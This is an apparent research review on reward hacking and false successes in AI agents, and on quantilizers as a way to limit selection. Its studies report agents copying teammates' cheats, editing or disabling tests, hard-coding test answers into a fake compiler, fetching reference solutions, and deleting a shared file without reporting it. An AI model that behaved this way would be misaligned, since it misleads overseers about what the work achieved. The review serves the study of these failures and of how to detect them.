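The mistake is in how the model updates. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the choice of box and $o$ what the player finds. After watching the expert, the right update is

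$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is what the choice reveals about the prize. A choice made in ignorance reveals nothing, so the model should drop that factor when the choice was its own:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the choice as an intervention rather than an observation. What the player finds in the box still counts as evidence in both cases.

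*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that can't identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people in the training data who named an author usually knew who it was. A guessed experimental result could become a premise for later text in the same way, and a user who prefers confident continuations would tend to keep it.

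Asking for success in the prompt can cause the same error. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action, so a model shouldn't treat the goal as evidence about the world. If a prompt says that somebody has proved a conjecture, a predictor will assign the conjecture a higher probability of being true, although the user's wish for a proof isn't evidence that it's true. Filtering candidate proofs with a real checker avoids this error, because no proof of a false conjecture will pass.

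Self-delusion matters less when the prompt already reveals what the expert knew. Douglas and colleagues also prove, for simple decision problems, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the error, and they confirm this with small models in simple games. A model that opens boxes itself finds a frog half the time and learns that its choices are not evidence of what the boxes contain. Modern assistants have been trained extensively on their own outputs, so they should be less prone to the error than a pure predictor. But retraining removes the error only if the feedback comes from the world. If the feedback is a record that can be faked, retraining teaches the model to predict and produce that record.

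### Agents that see an accepted cheat

AI agents now often work in teams and build on one another's accepted work. An agent that reads a successful cheat can learn how to cheat and infer that cheating is allowed, so its next attempts come from a different distribution. This mechanism requires no improbable history or hidden deceiver, and it differs from probabilistic conditioning, which rescales the probabilities of outcomes that the base distribution already contains.

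*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

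In live teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that saw a cheat were not chosen at random, so part of this gap may come from problems on which cheating was easier. Vaid therefore also tested agents with planted records. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in the record and 96% with one accepted cheat. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra the increase was from 17% to 58%.

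Luna's high starting rate is probably due to how the team instructions described acceptance. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when the instructions included one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Marking a cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat no longer suggests that cheating is allowed, but it still shows how to pass the test. Filtering final results well is therefore not enough if later agents can still see failed attempts. Vaid did not test whether deleting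 those attempts would stop the cheating from spreading.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This shows that not every capable model copies what it sees, but the reason for the difference is unclear because Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and only one kind of task.

Some results apply to a single user who feeds a model its own work. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting again with a short summary may therefore remove much of the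 effect of having seen the cheat.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nobody labelled the submissions. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied agents that remember their own earlier cheats. The researchers built text games with deliberate loopholes, along with software that recorded every use of a loophole. In one experiment, agents played ten word-guessing games in a row and could find a file containing the answer. Two of the five models never opened the file. The other three often took several games to open it for the first time, but after that they almost always opened it again.

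Further cheats were much more likely after a first one, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. An agent that has found the file no longer has to search for it, and a model that cheats early in a run may have been inclined to cheat in that run anyway. Vaid's planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

### When a cheat spreads along a chain

Whether a cheat takes over a long chain depends on how much honest work passes alongside it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code that had passed a flawed check, including cheats by models trained against that check. Each agent used the code as a reference for new tasks, and its own passing code became the next agent's reference.

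Let $x$ be a small share of cheats among the passing submissions. An agent that sees $k$ of them has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing a cheat. If it then cheats with probability $\theta$, and agents that see no cheat pass with probability $u$, the share of cheats in the next set of passing submissions is about $Rx$, where

$$R=\frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

Cheats spread if $R$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, $R$ is about 0.6 when honest attempts pass 80% of the time, but about 1.7 when they pass 30%. The formula leaves out cheats that agents invent, so it can't predict how the first cheat in a chain arises.

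The experiments fitted this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest submissions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where an agent's first attempt passed honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those chains, the code also gained more comments justifying the cheat, and these became more persuasive. Fakes already make up a larger share of passing results on hard tasks, and when those results feed into the next prediction, the scarcity of honest ones also helps the fakes spread.

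After seeing ten references from the most influential source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Vaid tested other versions on another task and found almost the reverse ordering of developers, so these figures are weak evidence of which company's models are safer in general. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received an error report, it went on to cheat in about 25% of those cases.

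### Training on the samples that passed

Selected results can also feed back through training. Filtering alone doesn't change the share of fakes among successes, but a model trained on the filtered samples may learn a method and apply it to new tasks.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 tampers with the record and always passes, while honest attempts pass 1% of the time. About 9% of passing samples are then fake, as in the running example. A model that learns to imitate them will tamper in about 9% of its attempts at new tasks. If its honest attempts still pass only 1% of the time, fakes will make up 91% of the next set of passing samples and 99.9% of the one after that. Each round multiplies the odds of tampering by 100, which is the ratio of the two pass rates. If training had raised the honest pass rate to 50%, the odds would only double each round.

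Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested what happens when a few cheats get through such a filter. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but they could also alter the problem or the program that checked the answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2% were cheats. The filter did nothing to remove the cheats, though it barely raised their share because nearly every solution passed.

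They then trained smaller models on the filtered solutions, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. The models hardly cheated before reinforcement learning. During it, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, and it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, while honest performance got worse. Without the training on filtered solutions, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat with or without that training, so a small contamination is dangerous for some models but not all.

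The way the models cheated suggests that they inherited the behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the problem instead. In another test, with data sets of equal size, including a larger share of cheating examples generally made models start cheating sooner.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this second stage raises the share of fakes among accepted answers. They assume a fixed check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are fake. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, fake and rejected answers, which give the changes to the model that make each group more likely fastest. Small training steps then raise $q$ exactly when

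$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also pushes the model towards fakes. The second is the push from training on the fakes themselves, and it gets stronger as fakes become more common.

The simplest case is a model with three possible answers, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable parameter for each. The condition then reduces to $2q-1>0$, so the share of fakes grows only if they already outnumber correct answers. Small steps therefore favour whichever accepted answer is already more common, whereas the ideal KL-penalised result multiplies correct and fake answers by the same factor.

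In a real network, the answers share parameters, so the tipping point can differ. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, training improved correctness when 10% of accepted answers were initially fake. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, using a check that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% fakes and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how far the process can go, but the task made copying unusually easy, so the result may not be typical.

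The rewards would have been the same if every accepted answer had been correct, so the check's feedback alone could not have revealed the problem. When Moya and colleagues also used the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

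## Whether longer search produces more false successes in coding agents

A coding agent writes a program, runs the tests, keeps what passes and builds on it, often for hours and without anyone reading the code. The earlier calculations suggest that longer search could produce more false successes, but studies from 2026 found mixed results. In tests of large programs, the gap between apparent and real success often grew as the search went on. Cheating did not measurably change when a second model chose each action, and it became less common when researchers selected whole agents by a hidden grade.

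### Passing the visible tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. These ranged from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Agents got a written specification and visible tests they could run as they worked. Hidden tests then checked the result.

The visible tests check one feature at a time, whereas the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test may require all of this in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure reward hacking by the gap

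$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes.

In most settings, agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search strategies in the study. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones.

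The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. However, size predicts the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

Some of this growth would happen without any cheating. Suppose every feature works on its own, any two features work together 90% of the time, and a hidden test passes only if every pair of features in it works together. A test that combines three features then passes 73% of the time, and one that combines six passes 21%. A failed hidden test may therefore result from an honest mistake.

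Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. They don't consider this deliberate, but their measure counts it as reward hacking.

They also tested a working C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision, without any exposure to SpecBench. It had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on tests that contained only valid programs. Agents working alone on the same task did worse, with a median gap of 55 points.

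SpecBench is therefore good evidence that false successes are common in large projects, but much weaker evidence that agents cheat.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, with mixed effects. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task had only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

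### How the gap changed during the search

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to organise a search. AIDE builds a tree of programs and keeps developing the one with the best visible score. Linear repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps track of the version with the best visible score.

One AIDE search shows how selection can discard real work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The finished "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE kept the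 version with the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Across all tasks, the typical gap never disappeared. With Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and clearly grew later in the search. It also grew under AIDE and Linear but was flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often rose.

Selection between programs can explain at most part of the growing gap, because the gap also grew for Linear, which doesn't choose between versions. The agent sees which visible tests fail and edits the program until they pass, which is closer to an intervention than to the filtering described in earlier sections. An edit can make a test pass without fixing the design problem that caused the failure.

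The final results don't show that any strategy is safest either. With Codex, AIDE had the best hidden scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with several models, AIDE had the largest gap.

A program can improve even as the gap between its visible and hidden test scores grows. If a compiler went from passing 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones to passing 95% and 70%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 25. The later version would still be better, though its visible score would be a less accurate measure of its quality. The comparison across search steps tracks only the gap, so it doesn't establish that users would generally do better by stopping early, but they would have in the case of the lookup table.

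### Reporting the best of many experiments

AI research systems often run many experiments and report the best one. In an earlier study, which they include with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured how often the best result was false. Three models from late 2025 ran 100-step searches for faster versions of 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out the heavy calculations in neural networks.

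The agents could see only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the chosen kernel into a full training program and measured how fast that ran. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training failed or was no faster.

The share of tasks with such a result rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that longer search produces more false successes. But the percentages are of all tasks, including those where the agent had not yet found an apparent speedup. False speedups can become more common simply because a longer search finds more apparent speedups, as with the pass/fail check in earlier sections.

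The study's overall rate for these kernels is higher, at 73.8%, so the direction of the change seems more reliable than its exact size. If 73.8% of all results are false speedups, then at least 73.8% of the apparent speedups are false, and a reader who saw only the reported speeds would usually be misled.

Some false speedups involve no trick and result only from the winner's curse described earlier. If a change has no effect on a kernel's speed and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 100 timings will still look about 2.5% faster on average.

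A real improvement can also fail the second measurement. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast speeds up training by only about 0.7%, which random variation could hide. The rates therefore mix exploits, luck and real improvements too small to matter.

Zhao and colleagues also had the agent review its own search for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. With a review after every new best score, hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on 10 optimisation problems from another benchmark. The review provided no new measurements, so the agent could only reinterpret the visible scores.

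### Choosing each action before it runs

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied selection on a much smaller scale. At each turn, one language model proposed four or eight actions, such as commands to run, and a stronger model chose one. The agents worked on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Tests checked the result after each attempt ended.

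The selector saw the task, the earlier actions and their results, but not the first model's reasoning. It also had to choose between the new proposals before any of them ran, so it judged them by how promising they looked.

Selection improved real performance. Qwen3.6, the weaker of the two models that proposed actions, passed 47.5% of attempts without selection, 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. K2-Horizon, the stronger model, improved from 73.3% to between 76% and 78%.

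Bhandari and colleagues then had a language model inspect all 2,300 passing attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or downloading a published solution. It flagged 17. Four were among the 430 passes without selection (0.9%), and 13 were among the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). Of those 13, nine occurred with four candidates and four with eight, so more candidates did not lead to more cheating.

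In three of the flagged attempts, the agent restored a corrected file from the project's history instead of fixing the bug. In three others, it made a program exit before reaching the code that crashed.

There are so few cases that, even if the attempts were independent, the data would be compatible with selection cutting the rate to about a quarter or tripling it. The judge may also have missed some cheats. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and plants detectable loopholes in the tasks instead. NIST, the US standards agency, says its own review of agent transcripts may have missed cases too.

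In one attempt at an ambiguous task, the selector itself picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code to look for the answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution. Choosing actions for apparent progress can evidently favour cheating, though it rarely did so here.

### Selecting research agents on a hidden grade

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², that selects the agents themselves instead of their programs or actions. In its inner loop, an agent tries to improve a piece of code according to a visible score. The outer loop rewrites the agent's instructions and search procedure, and keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's results get a better grade on data that the inner agent never sees.

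In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on GPU kernels, which had not been used in the selection. They measured 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel crashed in training, or if it was more than 2% faster by itself but kept less than half of that speedup in training.

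The original agent hacked in 55% of the combinations, an intermediate version in 39%, and the final version in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also hacked in 39%. The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging but far from conclusive, because it is a change from about 21 combinations to 12 and these versions all came from a single run.

Hiding the grade may have contributed to the fall. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score. A system that selected on the visible score could have accepted them. But the experiment didn't include a comparison run with such a system, so it can't show that hiding the grade caused the fall.

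The rewrites suggest other explanations. The final agent's prompts for writing code include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that general solutions are better. They also include a short summary of recent attempts, where the original agent's prompts had the full history. A model that sees fewer earlier hacks has fewer to copy, and Vaid found that cheats spread between agents even after a reviewer had rejected them. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

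The final agent lowers the scores of programs that look unusually good, in case those scores came from luck. The researchers could rule out this adjustment as an explanation, because it left the programs in the same order and so never changed which one the agent selected.

The grade was hidden only from the inner agent. The outer loop had access to the grades of earlier versions when it proposed new ones, and choosing the best of 100 agents could easily favour one with a lucky grade. Srikanth and colleagues tested the winner on four other benchmarks not used in the selection, and it beat the original agent on all of them. These results make its improvement much more credible than the winning grade alone would.

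### Why the results differ

The studies increased different things and counted different outcomes.

| Study | What increased | What counted as hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, large programs | Search steps | Failing hidden tests after passing visible ones | Gap often grew |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPU kernels | Search steps, from 10 to 100 | Faster kernel but no faster training | 26.4% to 57.8% of tasks |
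| Bhandari and colleagues | Candidate actions per turn, from 1 to 4 or 8 | Cheating that a judge found in a passing attempt | 0.9% to 0.7% of passes |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Accepted rewrites of the agent, from 0 to 7 | Less than half of the kernel's speedup surviving in training | 55% to 32% of combinations |

Only Zhao and colleagues tested longer search on a single task. In the turn-level study, selection shortened the attempts, which averaged 34 to 41 turns with it and 65 to 70 without it. Srikanth and colleagues gave every version of their agent the same 20 steps per kernel. Neither result therefore contradicts the finding that working longer against a visible score can produce more false successes.

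Much of the difference in the rates comes from the studies' different definitions. A program that fails hidden tests because of an ordinary bug adds to the SpecBench gap, but the judge in the turn-level study would not have flagged it. Even the two kernel studies use different rules. A kernel that is 1.5 times as fast by itself and makes training 1.1 times as fast would not count as hacking in the earlier study, but apparently would in the later one, because only a fifth of the gain carries over to training.

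False successes are also common in the turn-level study under a broader definition that includes every submission that failed the tests. Without selection, these made up about 49% of Qwen3.6's submissions. The share fell to 42% with four candidates and 39% with eight. For K2-Horizon, it stayed between 20% and 22%. Selection didn't make the problem worse under either definition, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain that result.

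The low starting rate is also only a partial explanation. It makes changes hard to detect, but a selector that always favoured cheats should still have had a visible effect. Choosing among eight actions can make a rare action up to eight times as likely at each turn (the n-times bound). With half as many turns, the share of cheats among passing attempts could have risen from 0.9% to about 4%, but it was 0.4%. The selectors evidently did not strongly favour cheats.

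The basis for selection seems to matter more. AIDE kept the lookup table because of its test score. A selector that chooses actions before they run has no such score to compare, and it may recognise a command that copies a solution as illegitimate. The selectors were also stronger than the models whose actions they judged, which probably helped. Bhandari and colleagues did not test weaker selectors, or selectors that could see each action's result, so it is unclear how much these factors matter.

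Another plausible cause is whether the agent can see the score that guides the search. In both studies by Zhao and colleagues, agents worked towards a visible score that also guided the search, and false successes became more common. In AIDE², the inner agent still worked towards a visible score, but a hidden one decided which agents survived. This fits the general argument for hidden tests, but the studies also differed in their models, search lengths and rules for counting hacks.

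### From a cheating rate to a share of accepted results

Models start from very different rates of cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly 80 times as high as Astra's.

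Differences this large affect how much harm further selection can do. If a user draws ten independent runs, the chance that at least one contains a cheat is about 8% at Astra's rate and almost 100% at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. An evaluator that always ranks cheats highest would therefore make cheating about ten times as common in Astra's selected results, but would less than double Gemini 3.8 Flash's already high rate. Two studies of the same search method could report very different effects just because they tested different models.

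These rates cover all runs, but a user keeps only the runs that pass a check, so the rates aren't the share of accepted results that are false. The table shows the share of accepted runs that would involve cheating, calculated with the earlier odds formula from made-up pass rates and three of the measured cheating rates.

| Cheating rate | All cheats and 80% of honest runs pass | All cheats and 10% of honest runs pass | 10% of cheats and 80% of honest runs pass |
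|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 8.0% | 9.8% | 47% | 1.1% |
| 62.8% | 68% | 94% | 17% |

Even a model with a modest cheating rate could produce many accepted cheats on hard tasks, where honest runs seldom pass. The cheating rate may also change with task difficulty, so a user would need to measure how often the model cheats, how often its cheats are accepted, and how often its honest runs pass on similar tasks.

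Cheating is also different from false success. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The tracker counts that as cheating, although the agent did free up the space. A program that passes its tests despite an unintentional bug is a false success without any cheating.

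Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured cheating among accepted results directly by auditing 22 models' attempts at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. On these tasks, that share was close to the models' propensity to cheat, which Kouremetis gives as 33.0%. The two figures could differ much more where cheats pass far more or far less often than honest work.

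## Limiting how strongly samples are selected

A user who can't remove fakes from the base distribution, or trust the evaluator to rank them low, can still limit how much selection raises the probability of a fake. One way is to choose a small $n$, because best-of-$n$ makes a fake at most $n$ times as likely as it is in the base distribution. But best-of-$n$ always keeps the highest-scoring sample, and the evaluator is often least reliable on the samples it scores highest. Other procedures use the scores without always keeping the top sample.

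### Picking at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. A $q$-quantilizer ranks samples from the base distribution by apparent score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. At $q=1$ it doesn't select at all, and as $q$ approaches zero it returns only the highest-scoring samples. In MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, the samples are actions an AI agent might take, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take them.

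A user of a predictor can easily approximate a quantilizer. To quantilize at 1%, they can draw 10,000 samples and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which may still be right for agents acting in the world.

The guarantee follows from the definition. Every sample above the cut-off has its probability divided by $q$, every sample below it gets probability zero, and a sample exactly at the cut-off may get something in between. The new probability $Q(x)$ is therefore never more than $p(x)/q$. If $c(x)$ is the harm that sample $x$ would do, and harm is never negative, then

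$$E_Q[c]=\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)=\frac{E_p[c]}{q}.$$

A 10% quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of a random sample, and a 1% quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If each fake counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, the expected harm is the chance of returning a fake. So if a fraction $f$ of samples are fake, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ returns a fake with probability at most $f/q$.

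The approximate version has the same bound. On average, 10,000 draws contain $10{,}000\,p(x)$ copies of $x$, and the user picks each copy with probability at most 1 in 100, so $x$ becomes at most 100 times as likely. The bound depends on the fraction kept, not the number of draws. Best-of-10,000, by contrast, can make a sample 10,000 times as likely.

MIRI adds that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any procedure with the same limit on expected harm. A procedure that makes some sample $t$ times as likely could do $t$ times the expected harm of the base distribution, because all the harm might come from that sample. To guarantee at most $1/q$ times the expected harm, a procedure must therefore make no sample more than $1/q$ times as likely, and the quantilizer gives the top samples as much probability as this cap allows. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer, but its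 output is on average at the 99th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

### Quantilizing the running example

The table shows how quantilizers perform in the running example, where 1% of samples are real successes and 0.1% are fakes, when the graded evaluator ranks every fake above every real success.

| $q$ | Fake | Real success | Visible failure | Share of fakes among successes |
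|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 89% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% | 78% | 9.1% |
| 1.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At $q=1\%$, the quantilizer returns a real success 90% of the time, whereas best-of-n never exceeded about 72%. But at $q=0.1\%$ it always returns a fake, because the top thousandth of the distribution contains only fakes. Best-of-1,000 has the same cap but returned a fake only 63% of the time, because some of its pools contained no fakes. A quantilizer can therefore be better or worse than best-of-n, depending on whether its top fraction extends well beyond the fakes.

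For any $q$ of 1.1% or more, the share of fakes among apparent successes is the same as with a pass/fail check. A larger $q$ makes fakes less likely only by returning more visible failures. If a user discards those failures and reruns the quantilizer until it returns an apparent success, the result will be fake 9.1% of the time, even at $q=10\%$. The quantilizer therefore limits the risk only for users who accept that they will often get nothing useful.

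### Choosing q

If the user will tolerate a chance $\rho$ of getting a fake, the bound is satisfied when $q\ge f/\rho$. With $f=0.1\%$ and $\rho=2\%$, $q$ must be at least 5%. At $q=5\%$, the user gets a real success 20% of the time.

The user also has to estimate $f$. The earlier check of 1,000 samples, which found no fakes, only limits $f$ to about 0.3%. With that limit, the user needs a $q$ of 15% to keep the same 2% tolerance, and would then get a real success only about 7% of the time. To justify a $q$ of 1%, the user would have to inspect about 15,000 samples without finding a fake.

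Inspecting selected samples takes less work. If 150 outputs of the quantilizer contain no fakes, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its outputs are fake. This estimate applies only while $q$, the evaluator and the kind of task stay the same. Either way, the inspector has to be able to recognise a fake.

### Unknown harms and unsafe base distributions

The bound on expected harm is useful only if the expected harm of the base distribution is known and small. Suppose one sample in a million does 10 million units of harm and the others do none. The average is 10 units, but someone inspecting 100,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of finding no harm. A 1% quantilizer could raise the average to 1,000 units.

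A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, objected that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed and doubted that anyone could find useful limits on the harm. The proof only needs the average harm to be finite, but the objection holds in practice because nobody can estimate an average that depends on disasters too rare to observe. Bounding the probability of a fake avoids this problem, but doesn't account for how much harm the fake would do.

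The base distribution may also be unsafe before any selection. Another commenter thought this risk mattered much more than the statistical downside of filtering. For the base distribution, Jermyn suggested a language model prompted to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, but conceded that the model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good.

Prompting for a more impressive result has a similar effect, because the prompted distribution becomes the base distribution. In the harder version of the running example, fakes outnumber real successes ten to one. A quantilizer that returns only apparent successes will then return a fake at least 91% of the time, unless the evaluator can rank real successes above fakes.

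*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related case, in which an agent sees false rewards in some states of its environment. The agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero if only a small fraction of states have false rewards. The loss is smaller when more states have genuinely high rewards, because the agent is then less likely to pick a state with a false one. Similarly, the fakes in the running example matter less when real successes outnumber them.

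Quantilizing repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. If a user quantilizes at each of $k$ stages of one project, the caps multiply to $(1/q)^k$, as they did for best-of-n in rounds. To keep the cap for a five-stage project at 100, the user would need a $q$ of about 40% at each stage. Separate projects are less of a problem because their expected harms add instead of multiplying.

### Does a quantilizer gain power only by becoming more dangerous?

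Jermyn argues that quantilizing offers little advantage over sampling from the predictor. A single sample from a model of good human behaviour is unlikely to be a plan to take over the world, but it is also unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Reducing $q$ makes both more likely. The model may then imitate a biologist more capable than any who exists, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

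Stronger selection also takes more computation. Halving $q$ adds one bit of selection and doubles the number of samples needed, so 20 bits take about a million samples. Jermyn thinks training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better way to gain capability.

One commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a direct optimizer, not safer than the predictor it samples from. It suits tasks where the base distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. The commenter added that developers might avoid the extra computation by training a second model on the filtered samples. But such a model can learn to produce the fakes that passed the filter.

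The running example supports part of Jermyn's argument. As $q$ falls from 100% to 1.1%, real successes and fakes both become 91 times as likely. Below 1.1%, only fakes become more likely. But a trade-off between power and danger can still be worth making. If a real success is worth 1, a visible failure 0 and a fake $-h$, the expected value for any $q$ of at least 1.1% is

$$\frac{0.01-0.001h}{q}.$$

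When $h$ is less than 10, lowering $q$ helps until it reaches 1.1%. When $h$ is more than 10, every choice of $q$ has a negative expected value, so the user should not rely on this predictor and evaluator.

Another objection is that a quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimizer that can output only a few bits, so anyone who doubts that such an optimizer is safe should doubt quantilizers too. If the base distribution is uniform over strategies of at most $n$ bits, there are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ of them, so a quantilizer with $q=2^{-(n+1)}$ must return the best one or one that scores equally well. Conversely, in a fixed list of strategies from a random-number generator, about one in $2^n$ is in the top fraction $2^{-n}$. The optimizer can therefore match the quantilizer by giving the position of one such strategy, which takes about $n$ bits.

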